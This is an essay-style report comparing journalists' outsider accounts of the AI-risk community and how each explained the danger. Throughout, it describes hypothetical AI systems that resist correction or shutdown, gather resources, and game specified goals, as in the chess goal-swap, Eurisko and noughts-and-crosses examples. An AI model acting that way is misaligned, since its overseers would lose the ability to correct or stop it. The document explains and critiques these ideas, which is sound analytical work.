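# Mark O'Connell's "To Be a Machine" and other outsiders' accounts of the AI-risk community

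## The AI-risk community and the writers who described it

*To Be a Machine* (2017), by the Irish writer Mark O'Connell, and *The AI Does Not Hate You* (2019), by the British science writer Tom Chivers, are non-fiction books for general readers. Both writers visited, as outsiders, the same small community of researchers and enthusiasts who believe that advanced artificial intelligence could end humanity. O'Connell wrote a literary portrait in which the fear of AI is one strange belief among several. Chivers explained the fear at length and studied the people who hold it. Since the two men looked at nearly the same thing, much of the difference between the books comes from their training, their reasons for going and the subject each had chosen. Other journalists have made similar visits since about 2015, and this report calls any portrait of the AI-risk community by a writer from outside it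 an "outsider account".

### The community around 2015

In *If Silicon Valley Types Are Scared of A.I., Should We Be?*, an essay adapted from the book, O'Connell (2017) named four organisations that devoted much of their effort to the risk of human extinction: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge and the Future of Life Institute in Boston. The Boston institute's scientific advisers included Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and, to O'Connell's puzzlement, the actors Alan Alda and Morgan Freeman. Nate Soares, then MIRI's new executive director, told O'Connell that fewer than ten people in the world worked full time on AI safety, and that four of them were in MIRI's building. Soares stood to benefit if the field looked neglected, and he presumably counted strictly, but the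 group would have been tiny even by a generous count.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, co-founded MIRI in 2000 as the Singularity Institute. The investor Peter Thiel helped fund its early work. The institute was named after the Singularity, the moment when machines become cleverer than people and the future stops being predictable. Yudkowsky at first looked forward to it. The magazine Arc quotes a 1998 declaration in which he gave the Singularity his “first allegiance” and promised to side with it against humanity if it came to a choice. He later came to believe that a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost every intellectual task, would kill everyone unless its makers had aligned it with human values. He has spent the years since trying to convince people of this.

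In 2009 Yudkowsky also started LessWrong, a website for essays on how people reason badly and how to reason better. He had come to think that he could not explain the danger of AI to people until they had learned to distrust their own intuitions. The readers who gathered there became known as the rationalists. Wood (2019), in *Superintelligence, Rationality, and the Race to Save the World*, summarizes their beliefs: too few people understand the biases in their own thinking, a community can teach better methods step by step, and the world badly underrates a set of risks to its whole future, including misconfigured superintelligence. Wood shares the worry about AI, so the summary is sympathetic, but it explains why so many members of a community devoted to clear thinking also campaign against the risk of extinction.

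The rationalists also overlapped with transhumanism, the movement that wants to use technology to overcome ageing, death and other human limits. In a *Book review* of Chivers, one long-standing participant says his connection with the rationalists began before they were distinct from the transhumanists. The overlap extended to the institutes. Olga Rachello recounts in The New Atlantis' *Lives of the Immortalists* that O'Connell talked to Anders Sandberg of the Future of Humanity Institute about copying human minds onto computers, which Sandberg described as part of a "nice scenario" for the species. Soares wanted to run his own mind on something better than a brain. The same people often had both this hope and a fear of AI, which is how O'Connell's book about living for ever came to include MIRI. A machine able to cure every disease would also be able to do a great deal else, and O'Connell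 told the podcaster Gerry Gaffney (2017), in *Transhumanism, immanence and existential risk*, that a great many transhumanists have a "visceral fear" of AI despite their optimism.

*Superintelligence* (2014) spread the worry beyond this circle. Its author was Nick Bostrom, the Swedish philosopher who had founded the Oxford institute in 2005. Poole, reviewing Chivers in the Spectator, credits the book with popularising the modern version of the problem, and O’Connell, who noticed a hardback copy on Soares’s almost bare desk, calls it a “surprise hit”. In August 2014 Musk wondered on Twitter whether humans were merely the “boot loader”, the small program that starts up a larger one, for digital superintelligence. Bill Gates said he could not understand why some people were unconcerned. The book was not the only cause of the change of mood, as Hawking’s much-quoted warning in the Independent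 had come out about two months before it. Chivers also credits the rationalists. In a passage that Marginal Revolution’s *The AI Does Not Hate You* reprints, he writes that they took an idea belonging to “fringe nerds on an email list” and made it one that sensible adults discuss.

The community that both writers described has since changed. Ough (2025) records in *The Misfit Prodigy* that the Future of Humanity Institute closed on 16 April 2024. MIRI still operates, with Soares as its president. In *Nate Soares on Why AI Could Kill Us All*, Mounk introduces him as the co-author, with Yudkowsky, of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a title that states their present view bluntly.

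### The argument

The phrase “existential risk” is Bostrom’s. In a 2002 paper he defined it as a risk whose bad outcome would either wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. The second half of the definition covers futures where people survive but can never recover, for instance under a tyranny that nobody can overthrow. O’Connell explains the term more narrowly, as the “absolute annihilation of the species”, and distinguishes it from “mere catastrophes” such as nuclear war and pandemics. Bostrom classifies risks by outcome, not cause, so a pandemic that killed everyone would qualify. AI existential risk is therefore the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or permanently destroys humanity’s prospects.

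The community’s case for taking that possibility seriously has four steps, and the later ones lean on the earlier.

The argument for AI risk starts from the claim that machines may come to exceed us. Brains are physical objects, and rather slow ones. A passage from O'Connell's book that appears in Dublin Review of Books' *Thinking Machines* (2017) gives the firing rate of neurons as 200 hertz, against gigahertz for transistors, and the speed of nerve signals as about 100 metres a second, whereas computer signals can approach the speed of light. Those figures measure speed, not understanding, so the claim also assumes that a computer could think. Many in the community add that an AI good at designing AI would improve itself very quickly, a process the rationalists call "foom". Foom makes the argument more frightening, but the argument would still apply if machines overtook us slowly.

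The next step in the argument is that intelligence does not guarantee humane goals. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. "Intelligence" here means skill at finding means to ends, so a brilliant machine could be devoted to something pointless, much as a chess program does not become kinder as it gets stronger. The thesis is about what is possible, so it implies that we can't assume a sufficiently intelligent machine would automatically be good, but it gives no reason to expect any particular machine to have a bad goal.

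The designers must therefore supply the goal, and goals are hard to specify. People leave most of what they want unsaid because other people can fill in the rest. A machine that acts on the instruction as given lacks that background, so it gives no weight to anything the instruction omits. A goal that the machine fulfils as stated but not as its makers meant is called misspecified.

Finally, a powerful system with the wrong goal could destroy us as a side effect. Bostrom's standard illustration is an AI whose makers tell it to produce as many paperclips as possible. With superhuman ability, it eventually converts the entire planet into paperclips and paperclip factories. The machine doesn't malfunction or bear anyone ill will. But people are made of usable material, and they might try to turn it off, which would mean fewer paperclips. For the same reason, almost any goal gives a capable system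 grounds to protect itself and gather resources. Chivers took his title from a sentence of Yudkowsky's on the same point, which adds that the AI does not love you either, but can use your atoms for something else. In *Book Review*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson compares this to humans wiping out the woolly mammoth and the moa in much the same way, while busy with something else.

Opponents have an answer to nearly every step, and Wood lists the usual ones: superintelligence is a long way off; if it does arrive, people will easily control it; and if they fail, its intelligence will make it behave well. The last answer denies the orthogonality thesis. The answer about control targets a gap in the argument, since the four steps don't explain why no person or other AI could stop the faulty machine in time. According to the insider's *Book review*, many leading rationalists believe that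 one system will gain a decisive lead over all others once it crosses some threshold, perhaps human-level ability, a position the reviewer calls controversial. This position matters because, without such a lead, a misspecified goal might produce a terrible accident that the rest of the world could contain. The four steps also don't give a date or a probability, so someone can accept all of them and still disagree with Soares about how frightened to be.

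### O’Connell’s book

*To Be a Machine* was published in 2017 by Granta in Britain and Doubleday in the United States. Its subtitle is *Adventures Among Cyborgs, Utopians, Hackers, and the Futurists Solving the Modest Problem of Death*. O’Connell had a doctorate in English literature from Trinity College Dublin, on the novels of John Banville, and worked as a critic and essayist. He told Gaffney that he had “no real grounding in science at all”. In The Millions’ *Mark O’Connell Doesn’t Want to Be a Cyborg* (2017), he admitted that this had tormented him, because he could feel in his gut that a claim was insane but lacked the skills to take apart the argument for it. For a while he thought he was the last person who ought to write the book. He then decided that a “more literary sensibility” might be what the topic needed, though he conceded that this sounded a little self-serving. A writer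 who cannot test an argument will probably write more about the people making it.

Death is the book's main subject. O'Connell began thinking seriously about transhumanism around the time his son was born, when human frailty was much on his mind, and he says he started with some sympathy for the view that death is unacceptable. He visited Alcor, an Arizona company that stores the bodies and heads of the dead in the hope of reviving them, and a group near Pittsburgh who implant electronic devices under their own skin. He also rode with Zoltan Istvan, who campaigned for US president in a bus made to look like a coffin. AI risk has its own chapter, "Talkin' AI Existential Risk Blues", the sixth of twelve headings in the chapter list compiled by Harris (2017), in *To Be A Machine by Mark O'Connell [Annotated]*. Most of its material comes from O'Connell's meetings with Soares and with Stuart Russell,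 a Berkeley computer scientist.

Some reviewers overlook the chapter altogether. Rachello and the critic in the Dublin Review of Books both discuss the book at length without mentioning MIRI or its argument. Nicole Clark, in the Los Angeles Review of Books, does mention AI safety but misreads it. Clark treats a story of a machine that kills everyone while following orders as proof that transhumanists fail to think ahead, when people tell such stories to make others think ahead. The mistake is Clark's, but the book makes it easy to make by grouping the people who fear AI with the people who want to become machines.

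The prizes also recognised *To Be a Machine* as a book about death. O’Connell won the £30,000 Wellcome Book Prize on 30 April 2018. The award honours writing on how health and medicine touch people’s lives, and Edmund de Waal, who chaired the judges, praised the book as a study of “those who would choose to live forever”, according to The Irish Times’ *Mark O’Connell wins £30,000 Wellcome Book Prize for ‘To Be a Machine’*. In 2019 it became the first work of non-fiction to win the Rooney Prize for Irish Literature, according to Trinity College Dublin’s *Author Mark O’Connell awarded Rooney Prize for Irish Literature 2019* (2019).

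### Chivers’s book

Weidenfeld & Nicolson published *The AI Does Not Hate You* on 13 June 2019, with the subtitle *Superintelligence, Rationality and the Race to Save the World*. Its author had a first-class degree in philosophy from Liverpool and a master's from the Centre of Medical Law and Ethics at King's College London. He then spent seven years at the Daily Telegraph and three as a science writer at BuzzFeed, and the Royal Statistical Society gave him an award for explaining facts. He was not a computer scientist, but this background was close to ideal for writing about an argument that consists largely of thought experiments and probabilities.

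Chivers's publisher, Orion Books, describes the book as one about AI risk but "more importantly" about a community trying to think rationally. The split looks more even from the page numbers in Barnes & Noble's table of contents. Of 272 pages, 84 are in a part called "The Paperclip Apocalypse", which works through the argument in fifteen short chapters. The final part and a chapter on effective altruism (the movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with one's time and money) and AI add another 38, bringing the share on AI risk to about 45 per cent. About 66 pages cover the rationalists' methods, including Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. Much of the remainder is about the people: the decline of LessWrong, its members' shared life offline, and 30 pages under the heading "Dark Sides", where Chivers addresses the accusation that they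 are a cult.

The book's title has alternated between those two halves. Before publication, The Transmitter's contributor note *Tom Chivers* gave the title as *The Rationalists*. The book came out with Yudkowsky's line about AI as its title, and the same publisher reissued it in 2021 as *The Rationalist's Guide to the Galaxy*, according to Janklow & Nesbit UK's *Tom Chivers*.

These books can be compared with each other and with shorter treatments by their access, framing and stance. *Access* means whom a writer could meet, on what terms, and what the writer saw first-hand. *Framing* means the examples, comparisons and order of explanation the writer uses to present the risk. *Stance* means both the writer's attitude to the people and the writer's judgement of whether their claim is true, since a writer may like the people and doubt the claim.

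## How each writer got in and whom they met

### O'Connell's appointments in Berkeley

O'Connell met the AI-risk community by appointment, in its offices. He had read the warnings from Musk, Thiel and Hawking and wanted to know what exactly they were afraid of. At MIRI he met Nate Soares, who was in his mid-twenties and had just become executive director, having left a well-paid job at Google the year before. O'Connell noted his close-shaven head, his green T-shirt with the words "NATE THE GREAT", and that he wore no shoes and odd socks, one of them patterned with cogs and wheels. The room contained chairs, a whiteboard and a desk with a laptop and a copy of *Superintelligence*. O'Connell calls Soares's skull "monkish", but he also reports that the room was bare because Soares was new in the job.

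Soares told O'Connell that he had left Google because AI was what would kill him and everyone else. He was also "somewhat optimistic" that the AI field would wake up to the problem if MIRI and its allies made more people aware of it. As a director who thought publicity might help save the world, he had good reason to make time for a visiting writer. His claim about how few people worked on safety was part of the same effort to raise awareness, and O'Connell reports it without a second source.

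The interview ended before noon. O'Connell walked to the train thinking about Soares's phrase "default path". In the essay, he describes no one else on MIRI's staff and none of its research.

Stuart Russell's standing, unlike Soares's, did not depend on AI risk. He had written the most widely used university textbook on AI with Peter Norvig of Google. Almost as soon as O'Connell sat down, Russell showed him a passage that Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, had published in 1960. Wiener warned that if we cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, we had better be sure that its purpose is the one we really want. Russell then told the story of King Midas, from which he said he got "a lot of mileage". He had plainly given this lesson before. It was useful to a writer with no scientific background, but it came from someone already persuaded of the danger. The essay includes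 no AI researcher who thinks the danger is remote or the concern confused, so O'Connell has to raise all the doubts himself.

O'Connell met at least one other person from the institutes, Anders Sandberg in Oxford, but The Millions quotes Sandberg on biomedical enhancement of mental ability, not on AI risk. Neither the essay nor that interview mentions Yudkowsky or suggests that O'Connell met him. The omission matters because, without Yudkowsky and LessWrong, a reader of the essay can hardly tell that Soares belonged to a community, and the fear of AI seems to have come from billionaires and programmers.

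### Chivers on the fringe

Chivers got in through a review of *Superintelligence* that he wrote for the Telegraph around 2014. He recalled in a later interview that most journalists had compared the book with the Terminator films, but he had apparently understood it, and some rationalists emailed him. He began talking to them and reading what they read: Yudkowsky's "Sequences", the long run of essays at the core of LessWrong, and Slate Star Codex, the blog of a Californian psychiatrist who wrote as Scott Alexander. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, and Chivers, writing an article, asked Yudkowsky whether this was a step towards superintelligence. A literary agent then invited Chivers to lunch and proposed a book. By then he had known some of his subjects, at least by email, for about two years.

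Paul Crowley, a rationalist, took Chivers under his wing, and Chivers went to some of the community's meetings. Scott Aaronson says in his *Book review* that Chivers talked in person with many of the community's notable figures, in the Bay Area and elsewhere. Its two best-known writers, Alexander and Yudkowsky, kept their distance. Chivers said that Alexander has a reputation as the nicest man in the world but was stand-offish with him. Yudkowsky was also wary and, according to Aaronson, apparently agreed only to answer technical questions by Skype. Chivers admits that he never had an "all-access pass" and places himself on the fringe of the community.

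This would have severely limited a book about most groups. But the rationalists argue publicly on blogs and in comment threads that go back many years, so Chivers could read quarrels he had not witnessed. One began in 2014, when Aaronson described in a comment on his own blog how frightened he had been of women as a young man, and some feminist bloggers attacked him for it. Chivers called the comment "thoughtful and rather sweet". Aaronson is therefore a subject of the book as well as a reviewer of it, which may have influenced his judgment that it is a triumph.

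Chivers attributes the rationalists' wariness of journalists to the abuse they receive for saying what they think is true. Many of them, he thinks, lack a social filter and tend to voice opinions that other people would keep quiet about to avoid trouble. They come to expect more abuse from journalists. He does not blame them, and thinks suspicion of the press is probably a wise place to start.

The theory is flattering because it blames the trouble on candour. In the book he also gives a less flattering reason, which Aaronson summarises. Misogynists and white nationalists gathered on rationalist forums because people there would debate them politely, while other sites would have banned them, and outsiders began to associate the rationalists with them. A reporter looking for ugly opinions on those forums could find some, and would then have to decide how representative they were.

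### Sam Frank at the workshop

Sam Frank, an editor at the magazine Triple Canopy, got further into the AI-risk community than Chivers did, and several years earlier. Frank (2015) describes how in *Come With Us If You Want to Live*, his report for Harper's. He was a democratic socialist whom police had arrested during the Occupy Wall Street protests of 2011. Some months later he came across notes from Peter Thiel's lectures on start-ups, which he found repellent but couldn't stop reading. The notes led him to LessWrong, which seemed to him "written as if for aliens".

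Frank met his first rationalist by accident. In June 2013 he walked out of a talk at a futurist conference in New York, and Michael Vassar, who was standing by the coffee urn, asked him what he had thought of it. Vassar had been president of MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, until the previous year. He explained a theory of everything that included heroes. Frank backed away and went home, but he sought Vassar out the next day, and a month later he flew to San Francisco.

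Yudkowsky met Frank in person. Frank wore a T-shirt from a teenage mathematics camp, printed with a summary of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Yudkowsky asked whether it was "an accurate reflection of your abilities", then talked for eight minutes about probability and game theory. At the end he suggested that Frank turn his recorder back on for a final thought about the rationalists as the next stage of the Enlightenment. A few years later, Yudkowsky spoke to Chivers over Skype and took technical questions. Articles like Frank's may have made him more careful, or he may just have been busier.

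The day after the interview Frank joined a long-weekend workshop at the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), an organisation linked to MIRI that teaches people to reason better. He shared a room, attended about six hours of classes a day and stayed for the party. A German student told him that part of his brain still called the AI threat "crazy talk", but that the probabilities had persuaded him. The student put the chance of getting through another century without an intelligence explosion at only about 30 per cent. Andrew Critch, one of CFAR's founders, wept during the closing speech out of gratitude for what psychology had discovered. A note on the wall read, in part, "i am not alone". One of Frank's roommates, a Google scientist, called the others the nicest people you could meet, and then wondered whether effective, rational people would be there at all.

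Frank saw joy in people who had found their peers after years of isolation. He also dwells on Yudkowsky's grimaces and Vassar's ill-fitting jacket, and he found the workshop insular and "witheringly focused on productivity". Some rationalist readers thought his account affectionate, while one complained that the personal details came close to character assassination. Frank said afterwards that things that had seemed weird at first came to seem more normal, but that this took months.

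### Metz and Scott Alexander's name

Cade Metz, a technology reporter at the New York Times, started with a good deal of trust because others vouched for him. In June 2020 he was preparing an article about Slate Star Codex, originally about how remarkably early the rationalists had been to see the danger of Covid-19. Aaronson wrote that month in *Pseudonymity as a trivial concession to genius* that he had known and trusted Metz from Metz's reporting on quantum computing. Chivers (2021) also talked to Metz, and did his best to reassure Alexander and other rationalists that the article would be in good faith.

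Then Metz said he would print Alexander's real surname. "Scott Alexander" is the blogger's first and middle names. In *Statement on New York Times Article*, Alexander gives two reasons for objecting. He thought patients who could read his daily opinions would have too personal a relationship with their psychiatrist, which he describes as the standard view in his profession. He also feared for his safety because he had heard of strangers stalking or attacking internet celebrities. He deleted the whole blog in protest, and 513,000 people read the post he left condemning the newspaper.

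The Times argues that it should normally print what it knows. The Desk (2020), a media news site, quoted a Times editor named Corbett, who said that the paper tries to balance fairness and privacy against its "chief goal: to tell readers what we know". Metz gave his own reasons in a 2024 interview with Zack M. Davis, a rationalist blogger, who published an edited transcript as *My Interview With Cade Metz on His Reporting About Slate Star Codex* (ZMD, 2024). Metz said that Alexander was worth writing about because he was influential, and that a reporter covering such a person withholds a fact only for a really good reason, such as danger in a war zone. He added that he had found Alexander's name in less than five minutes.

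That last argument is weaker than it sounds because, as a reader pointed out below the transcript, Metz started from the blog and looked for the name, while Alexander was worried about a patient who started from the name and found the blog. That was presumably much harder until a national newspaper connected the two. Alexander's argument about safety is weakened more, because anyone hostile enough to stalk a blogger could also have found the name in five minutes. Metz also had a fair point when he said that Alexander had chosen to be a popular writer while practising as a psychiatrist. But he never quite explained to Davis what readers would have lost if he had left the surname out.

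"Silicon Valley's Safe Space" appeared in February 2021. By then Alexander had left his job, taken steps to protect himself and started a new blog under his real name. The article therefore no longer exposed him, and the argument moved to its contents. In *The Framers and the Framed*, The Scholar's Stage complained that people kept conflating separate questions. Two of them do need separate answers: whether Metz was entitled to name Alexander, and whether he described him accurately.

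The critics have the stronger case on the accuracy of at least one passage. Metz wrote that Alexander had "aligned himself with Charles Murray", and added that Murray had proposed a link between race and IQ. In the post Metz was referring to, Alexander agreed with Murray that telling a middle-aged trucker to learn to code is no use, and that a basic income would do more for the poor. Chivers points out that race does not come up in the post, and judged that the article came "perilously close to outright misrepresentation". Metz replied to Davis that the sentence was true and that Alexander and his community often danced around the subject of race. That may be a reason to report on the subject, but this post is not evidence of it.

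Alexander also believes that the newspaper was punishing him for the embarrassment, a much more serious charge. His evidence is the article's tone and warnings from unnamed people "in the know". Metz denied any unfairness and said he had tried to give every side its due. But he reported that the journalist Kelsey Piper, who knew the community, felt it could be unfair to discuss both critics and supporters. Piper told Davis that she had instead suggested ways to check whether the blog drew people to the far right, such as its yearly reader survey. Metz said he had gone over everything with her before publication and that she objected only later.

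Metz lost some of his sources because of the article. Aaronson was at first willing to keep helping him, but within days he explained in *Archive for February, 2021* that working with Metz again, even on quantum computing, would reward bad journalism. He wanted to know how the story about Covid had vanished. The journalist Eric Newcomer, who publicly defended the Times article, didn't get much from Alexander either. Alexander replies in Newcomer's *Weekend reading* that he doesn't want any more pieces about himself.

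### Access and sympathy

The writers who came closest were not always the kindest. Frank spent a long weekend among the rationalists and still thought their rationalism "a failure of the imagination". Chivers, who says he stayed on the fringe, wrote so warmly that Aaronson expected critics to call him a closet rationalist. His sympathy also came before most of his access, since the rationalists wrote to him because they liked his review. His sympathy may have grown as he got to know them. Chivers has said that when he disagrees with Crowley or with Anna Salamon, who ran CFAR, his first reaction is that he is probably wrong, which is awkward for a reporter whose sources they are.

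Metz is the clearest case of a writer who had access to the community without agreeing with it. By 2025 he was writing a book about the community and having long conversations with Davis and with Vassar, whom Frank had also met. That August he published another article in the Times, on what he called Silicon Valley's "techno-religion". ZMD (2025) told him in *My Interview With Cade Metz on His Reporting About Lighthaven* that the article was slightly worse than expected. Davis (2025) followed up with a long email arguing that religion was the wrong comparison. Metz answered that Davis had explained his position well and that other people's positions deserved space too.

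Four writers, none of them let in at random, are too few to separate the effect of access from that of politics, temperament or an employer's rules. But how they got in does seem to have affected what they noticed. Frank came through Thiel and Vassar, and he used the phrase "apocalyptic libertarians" in his subtitle, although only 40 of the 1,636 LessWrong readers in the survey he cites called themselves reactionaries. Chivers came through Bostrom's book and found people with an argument to test.

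## How each writer explained the danger

### O'Connell and King Midas

O'Connell begins with the newspapers, where most of his readers would have begun in 2017. Broadsheets often illustrated articles about dangerous AI with the red-eyed killer robot from the Terminator films and quoted somebody famous. Musk had called AI "our greatest existential threat" and spoken of "summoning the demon". Thiel thought people spent far too much time on climate change and far too little on AI. Hawking had warned that creating AI might be the last great event in human history. O'Connell admits that these men "may not have been experts in AI, as such", but he was impressed that the alarm came from people who stood for the culture's faith in machines, when he would have expected it from Luddites. Their alarm was more a reason to look into the claim than to believe it. He wondered if they meant something like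 *2001: A Space Odyssey*, where a computer malfunctions and stops people from shutting it down, or Terminator, where machines become conscious and turn on us.

Soares gave O'Connell a partial explanation, which was that the future gets very hard to predict once it contains things smarter than people, just as a chimp can't foresee what will happen while people are about. O'Connell adds a comparison with the rats and monkeys in our laboratories, to whom our actions presumably make no sense. Both comparisons are about understanding. A chimp can't predict a vet any better than it can predict a poacher, so our failure to follow a cleverer mind doesn't imply that it will harm us. O'Connell nevertheless goes straight from incomprehension to the end of human dominance, "and very possibly the end of human existence". His laboratory comparison makes this step seem more plausible because readers know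 what tends to happen to those animals.

Russell explained the danger by starting from the Wiener passage, in which the machine acts too fast for anyone to step in. He said the trouble was that people can't say exactly what they want, and insisted that he was not talking about machines that go rogue and form their own goals. King Midas presumably wanted to turn things into gold when he chose, but he asked Dionysus for a power he couldn't stop using, and got it. His food and drink turned to gold, and eventually so did his child. O'Connell follows this with a modern version, in which someone tells a massively powerful AI to eliminate cancer. The AI works out that the surest way is to destroy every species whose cells might divide out of control, and does so before anyone notices the mistake.

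This is a very good introduction. In a few paragraphs it replaces the image of the Terminator with the idea that a misspecified goal can kill without malice. But O'Connell makes the cancer machine sound as if it had misunderstood. He writes that it has "no reason to believe" that it failed, which invites the obvious reply that anything clever enough to cure cancer would know we didn't mean that. The people who make the argument agree that it would know. They claim, based on the orthogonality thesis, that knowing what people meant would not change the machine's goal. O'Connell never explains this in the essay, so a reader who thinks of the reply may well believe they have refuted the whole argument.

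O'Connell's explanation also relies too much on speed. In Wiener's passage and in the cancer story, nobody corrects the machine because there isn't time. Midas did have time. In Ovid's version, he begs for release and the god lets him wash the gift off in a river. The full argument doesn't depend on speed, because the machine also has a reason to protect itself. O'Connell touches on this idea when he mentions *2001*, but he treats the computer that resists being shut down as the kind of thing newspapers put into people's heads. The full argument includes that resistance, though it doesn't require the computer to malfunction. O'Connell also doesn't explain how one machine could acquire the power to kill everything without any government or other machine stopping it.

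Soares has since changed his emphasis. Greenberg (2025) introduced a podcast interview with him, *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?*, by asking about "alien drives" that emerge in training and about AI systems that are "grown" rather than "crafted". Developers who grow an AI never state a wish the way Midas did, so more careful wording would not remove the danger.

O'Connell's phrase "mere catastrophes" doesn't fit Bostrom's definition. This is a smaller fault, but it makes AI look like the only thing these people feared, and so makes them seem odder than they were. The phrase does have some basis in how the community talked. Soares called climate change one of the "other catastrophic risks", though he was comparing how much attention each risk gets. *The Doomsday Invention*, Khatchadourian's 2015 New Yorker profile of Bostrom, describes a meeting at the Oxford institute about whether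 a famine across a continent could set off events that end in extinction. If it could, a "merely catastrophic risk" might deserve to be taken as seriously as an existential one. The researchers used the distinction but were still arguing about where to draw the line, while O'Connell writes as if that were settled.

### Chivers and the chess machine

Chivers had room for the steps that O'Connell skipped. His chapters, as listed at Barnes & Noble, closely follow the order of the argument. "You can be intelligent, and still want to do stupid things" comes before "If you want to achieve your goals, not dying is a good start". He turns next to chess, then to rapid self-improvement, and then to "But can't we just keep it in a box?", which a sceptical reader would be asking by that point.

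The chess chapter, whose title begins "If I stop caring about chess", explains why a machine would hold on to its goal. Suppose a machine that can rewrite its own program has one goal, U, which is to win as many games as possible. It considers swapping U for another goal, V, such as growing tomatoes. Its only standard for judging the swap is U. With V it would tend tomatoes and hardly play, so it expects to win fewer games if it swaps, and it keeps U. It would be content with V afterwards, but that makes no difference. The machine would judge a change proposed by a programmer the same way, so a machine with the wrong goal has a reason to prevent its makers from correcting it. An ordinary chess program doesn't do this, because it only chooses between moves. The reasoning applies to systems that can consider their own future, which are the kind the community's argument is about.

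Peter McCluskey, the long-standing participant in the community who wrote the first *Book review* mentioned above, thinks the title alone is a good explanation of why a simple AI would keep caring about its most basic goals. He is less happy with Chivers's attempt to extend the point to minds like ours. Chivers uses the example of Odysseus, whose crew tied him to the mast so he could hear the Sirens without steering for the rocks. Chivers says the Sirens would rewrite Odysseus's utility function, the rule that ranks outcomes by how much he wants them. On that reading, the ropes protect his present goals from his future ones.

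McCluskey objects that the Sirens might leave a listener's wants alone and instead persuade him to expect the wrong things. Homer gives this some support, since his Sirens falsely predict that whoever listens will sail home happier and wiser. The difference between a false belief and a wrong goal matters for machines, because a machine with a false belief has reason, given its goals, to welcome correction, while one with the wrong goal has reason to resist it. McCluskey also warns that laymen confuse subgoals with ultimate goals when they apply the idea to people. Someone who gives up chess for tennis may have wanted enjoyment all along, and readers who object that people change their goals all the time often have such cases in mind. Even so, the idea has a clear meaning for agents that researchers can model mathematically, but it's far from obvious that people, or machines built to resemble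 them, are such agents.

Chivers also gave a real example. Researchers evolved programs to play noughts and crosses against one another, and one of them began making moves billions of squares away from the board. Its opponent crashed trying to model all those squares, so the first program won by default. The researchers had wanted good play but had rewarded wins. The program needed no malice and hardly any intelligence, and it needed no plan because evolution of this kind keeps whatever happens to win. The case is therefore good evidence that goals are hard to specify, but it is no evidence that a machine would scheme to protect its goals.

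In a later interview, Chivers compared the danger to YouTube's recommendation system, whose goal was to maximise clicks or attention. He said it suggested more and more radical videos until some viewers ended up with conspiratorial views, which neither society nor the company wanted. How often this happens is disputed, but the comparison is easy to follow because most readers have used YouTube. Its weakness is that the company could have changed the goal whenever it liked, and presumably hesitated because attention makes money. Readers can also accept the example without taking the literal danger seriously. A commenter below Aaronson's *Book review* uses the same case to argue that AI risk works extremely well as a metaphor for what companies already do but fails as a literal forecast, since nobody will ever grind people down for the iron in their blood.

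McCluskey's main complaint about Chivers's explanation is that it offers only "vague hints" about why other AIs could not stop a bad one. The chapter on "foom" provides part of the explanation. If AI systems double in ability once a year, a system that is a month ahead is about 6 per cent better than its rivals, which could presumably contain it together. If they double once a week, the same lead makes it about twenty times better. McCluskey thinks one system might win decisively even without foom, but he doesn't say how, so the community is partly responsible for the gap. More generally, he blames most of the book's near misses on rationalists who hadn't worked out how to explain their ideas or were confused themselves.

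McCluskey also raises a difficulty with the phrase "why you have to get it right first time", from one of Chivers's chapter titles. Chivers reports that Holden Karnofsky, who ran the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, wanted treaties requiring developers to submit any design for human-level AI to outside scrutiny before switching it on. McCluskey replies that this assumes a handful of launches, like the first atomic bomb or the first moon landing. He expects hundreds of attempts that look as if they might succeed, and would not be surprised by millions, some a day apart and differing by a single number. In that case nobody would know which attempt was the first. Inspectors would have a hopeless job, although developers might also get more warnings than the phrase suggests.

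Reviewers disagreed about how well these explanations read. In *Could AI enslave humanity before it destroys it entirely?*, Poole (2019) found Chivers's account of the movement "rather dishevelled" and preferred a new book by Russell, finding it better reasoned and more orderly. Wood, who had often given up on LessWrong essays before reaching the point, was grateful for short, fast-moving chapters.

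### Khatchadourian and Ough on Bostrom

Khatchadourian had already made many of these points in a November 2015 magazine article. His first comparison, taken from Bostrom, is between people and gorillas. Both are primates, but people dominate the planet and gorillas are close to extinction. This resembles Soares's remark about chimps but is about power, not prediction. It also differs from the King Midas story, which is about a badly worded wish, because people endangered gorillas by wanting other things and being stronger. The argument needs both comparisons, because Midas illustrates how a machine could end up with the wrong goal, and the gorillas illustrate why we might be unable to do anything about it.

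Khatchadourian also retells the fable that opens *Superintelligence*. Some sparrows decide to raise an owl to protect and advise them, and put off studying how to tame owls until they have found an egg. The fable works well as a warning about doing things in the wrong order, but it is a little unfair because readers already know that owls are inclined to eat sparrows.

Khatchadourian's real-life example is Eurisko, a program from 1981 that taught itself a naval war game by playing ten thousand matches. It beat its human opponents in a national tournament with thousands of small, immobile ships, most of them expendable. The losers insisted on new rules, and the next year it won again by sinking its own damaged ships. Khatchadourian calls the first strategy "morally grotesque" and asks what would happen if such a program had broad abilities and access to the internet. Bostrom argues that even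 with a harmless objective, it might gather resources and make sure that nobody could turn it off, with as little regard for people as people have for ants. O'Connell left out this argument, which Khatchadourian explains in a sentence. Khatchadourian also addresses the suggestion that a machine limited to answering yes or no would be safe. If asked whether someone could turn a DeLorean into a time machine, it might test the idea by using a police computer to impound a car.

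Khatchadourian also quoted AI researchers who disagreed. Oren Etzioni, the head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, spoke of a "Frankenstein complex", and another researcher compared the concern to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. At an earlier meeting in Asilomar, California, others had raised more searching objections to foom, asking whether software could rewrite itself without breaking and whether intelligence could rise sharply without slow learning from experience. Etzioni's objection was mainly about timing. He told Khatchadourian that nobody responsible would predict "anything remotely like A.I." within five to ten years. Russell had an anecdote for this too. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power as "moonshine", and Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction the next day. Etzioni's forecast now looks poor, since its ten years ended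 in 2025, though Rutherford's mistake doesn't show that today's doubters are wrong.

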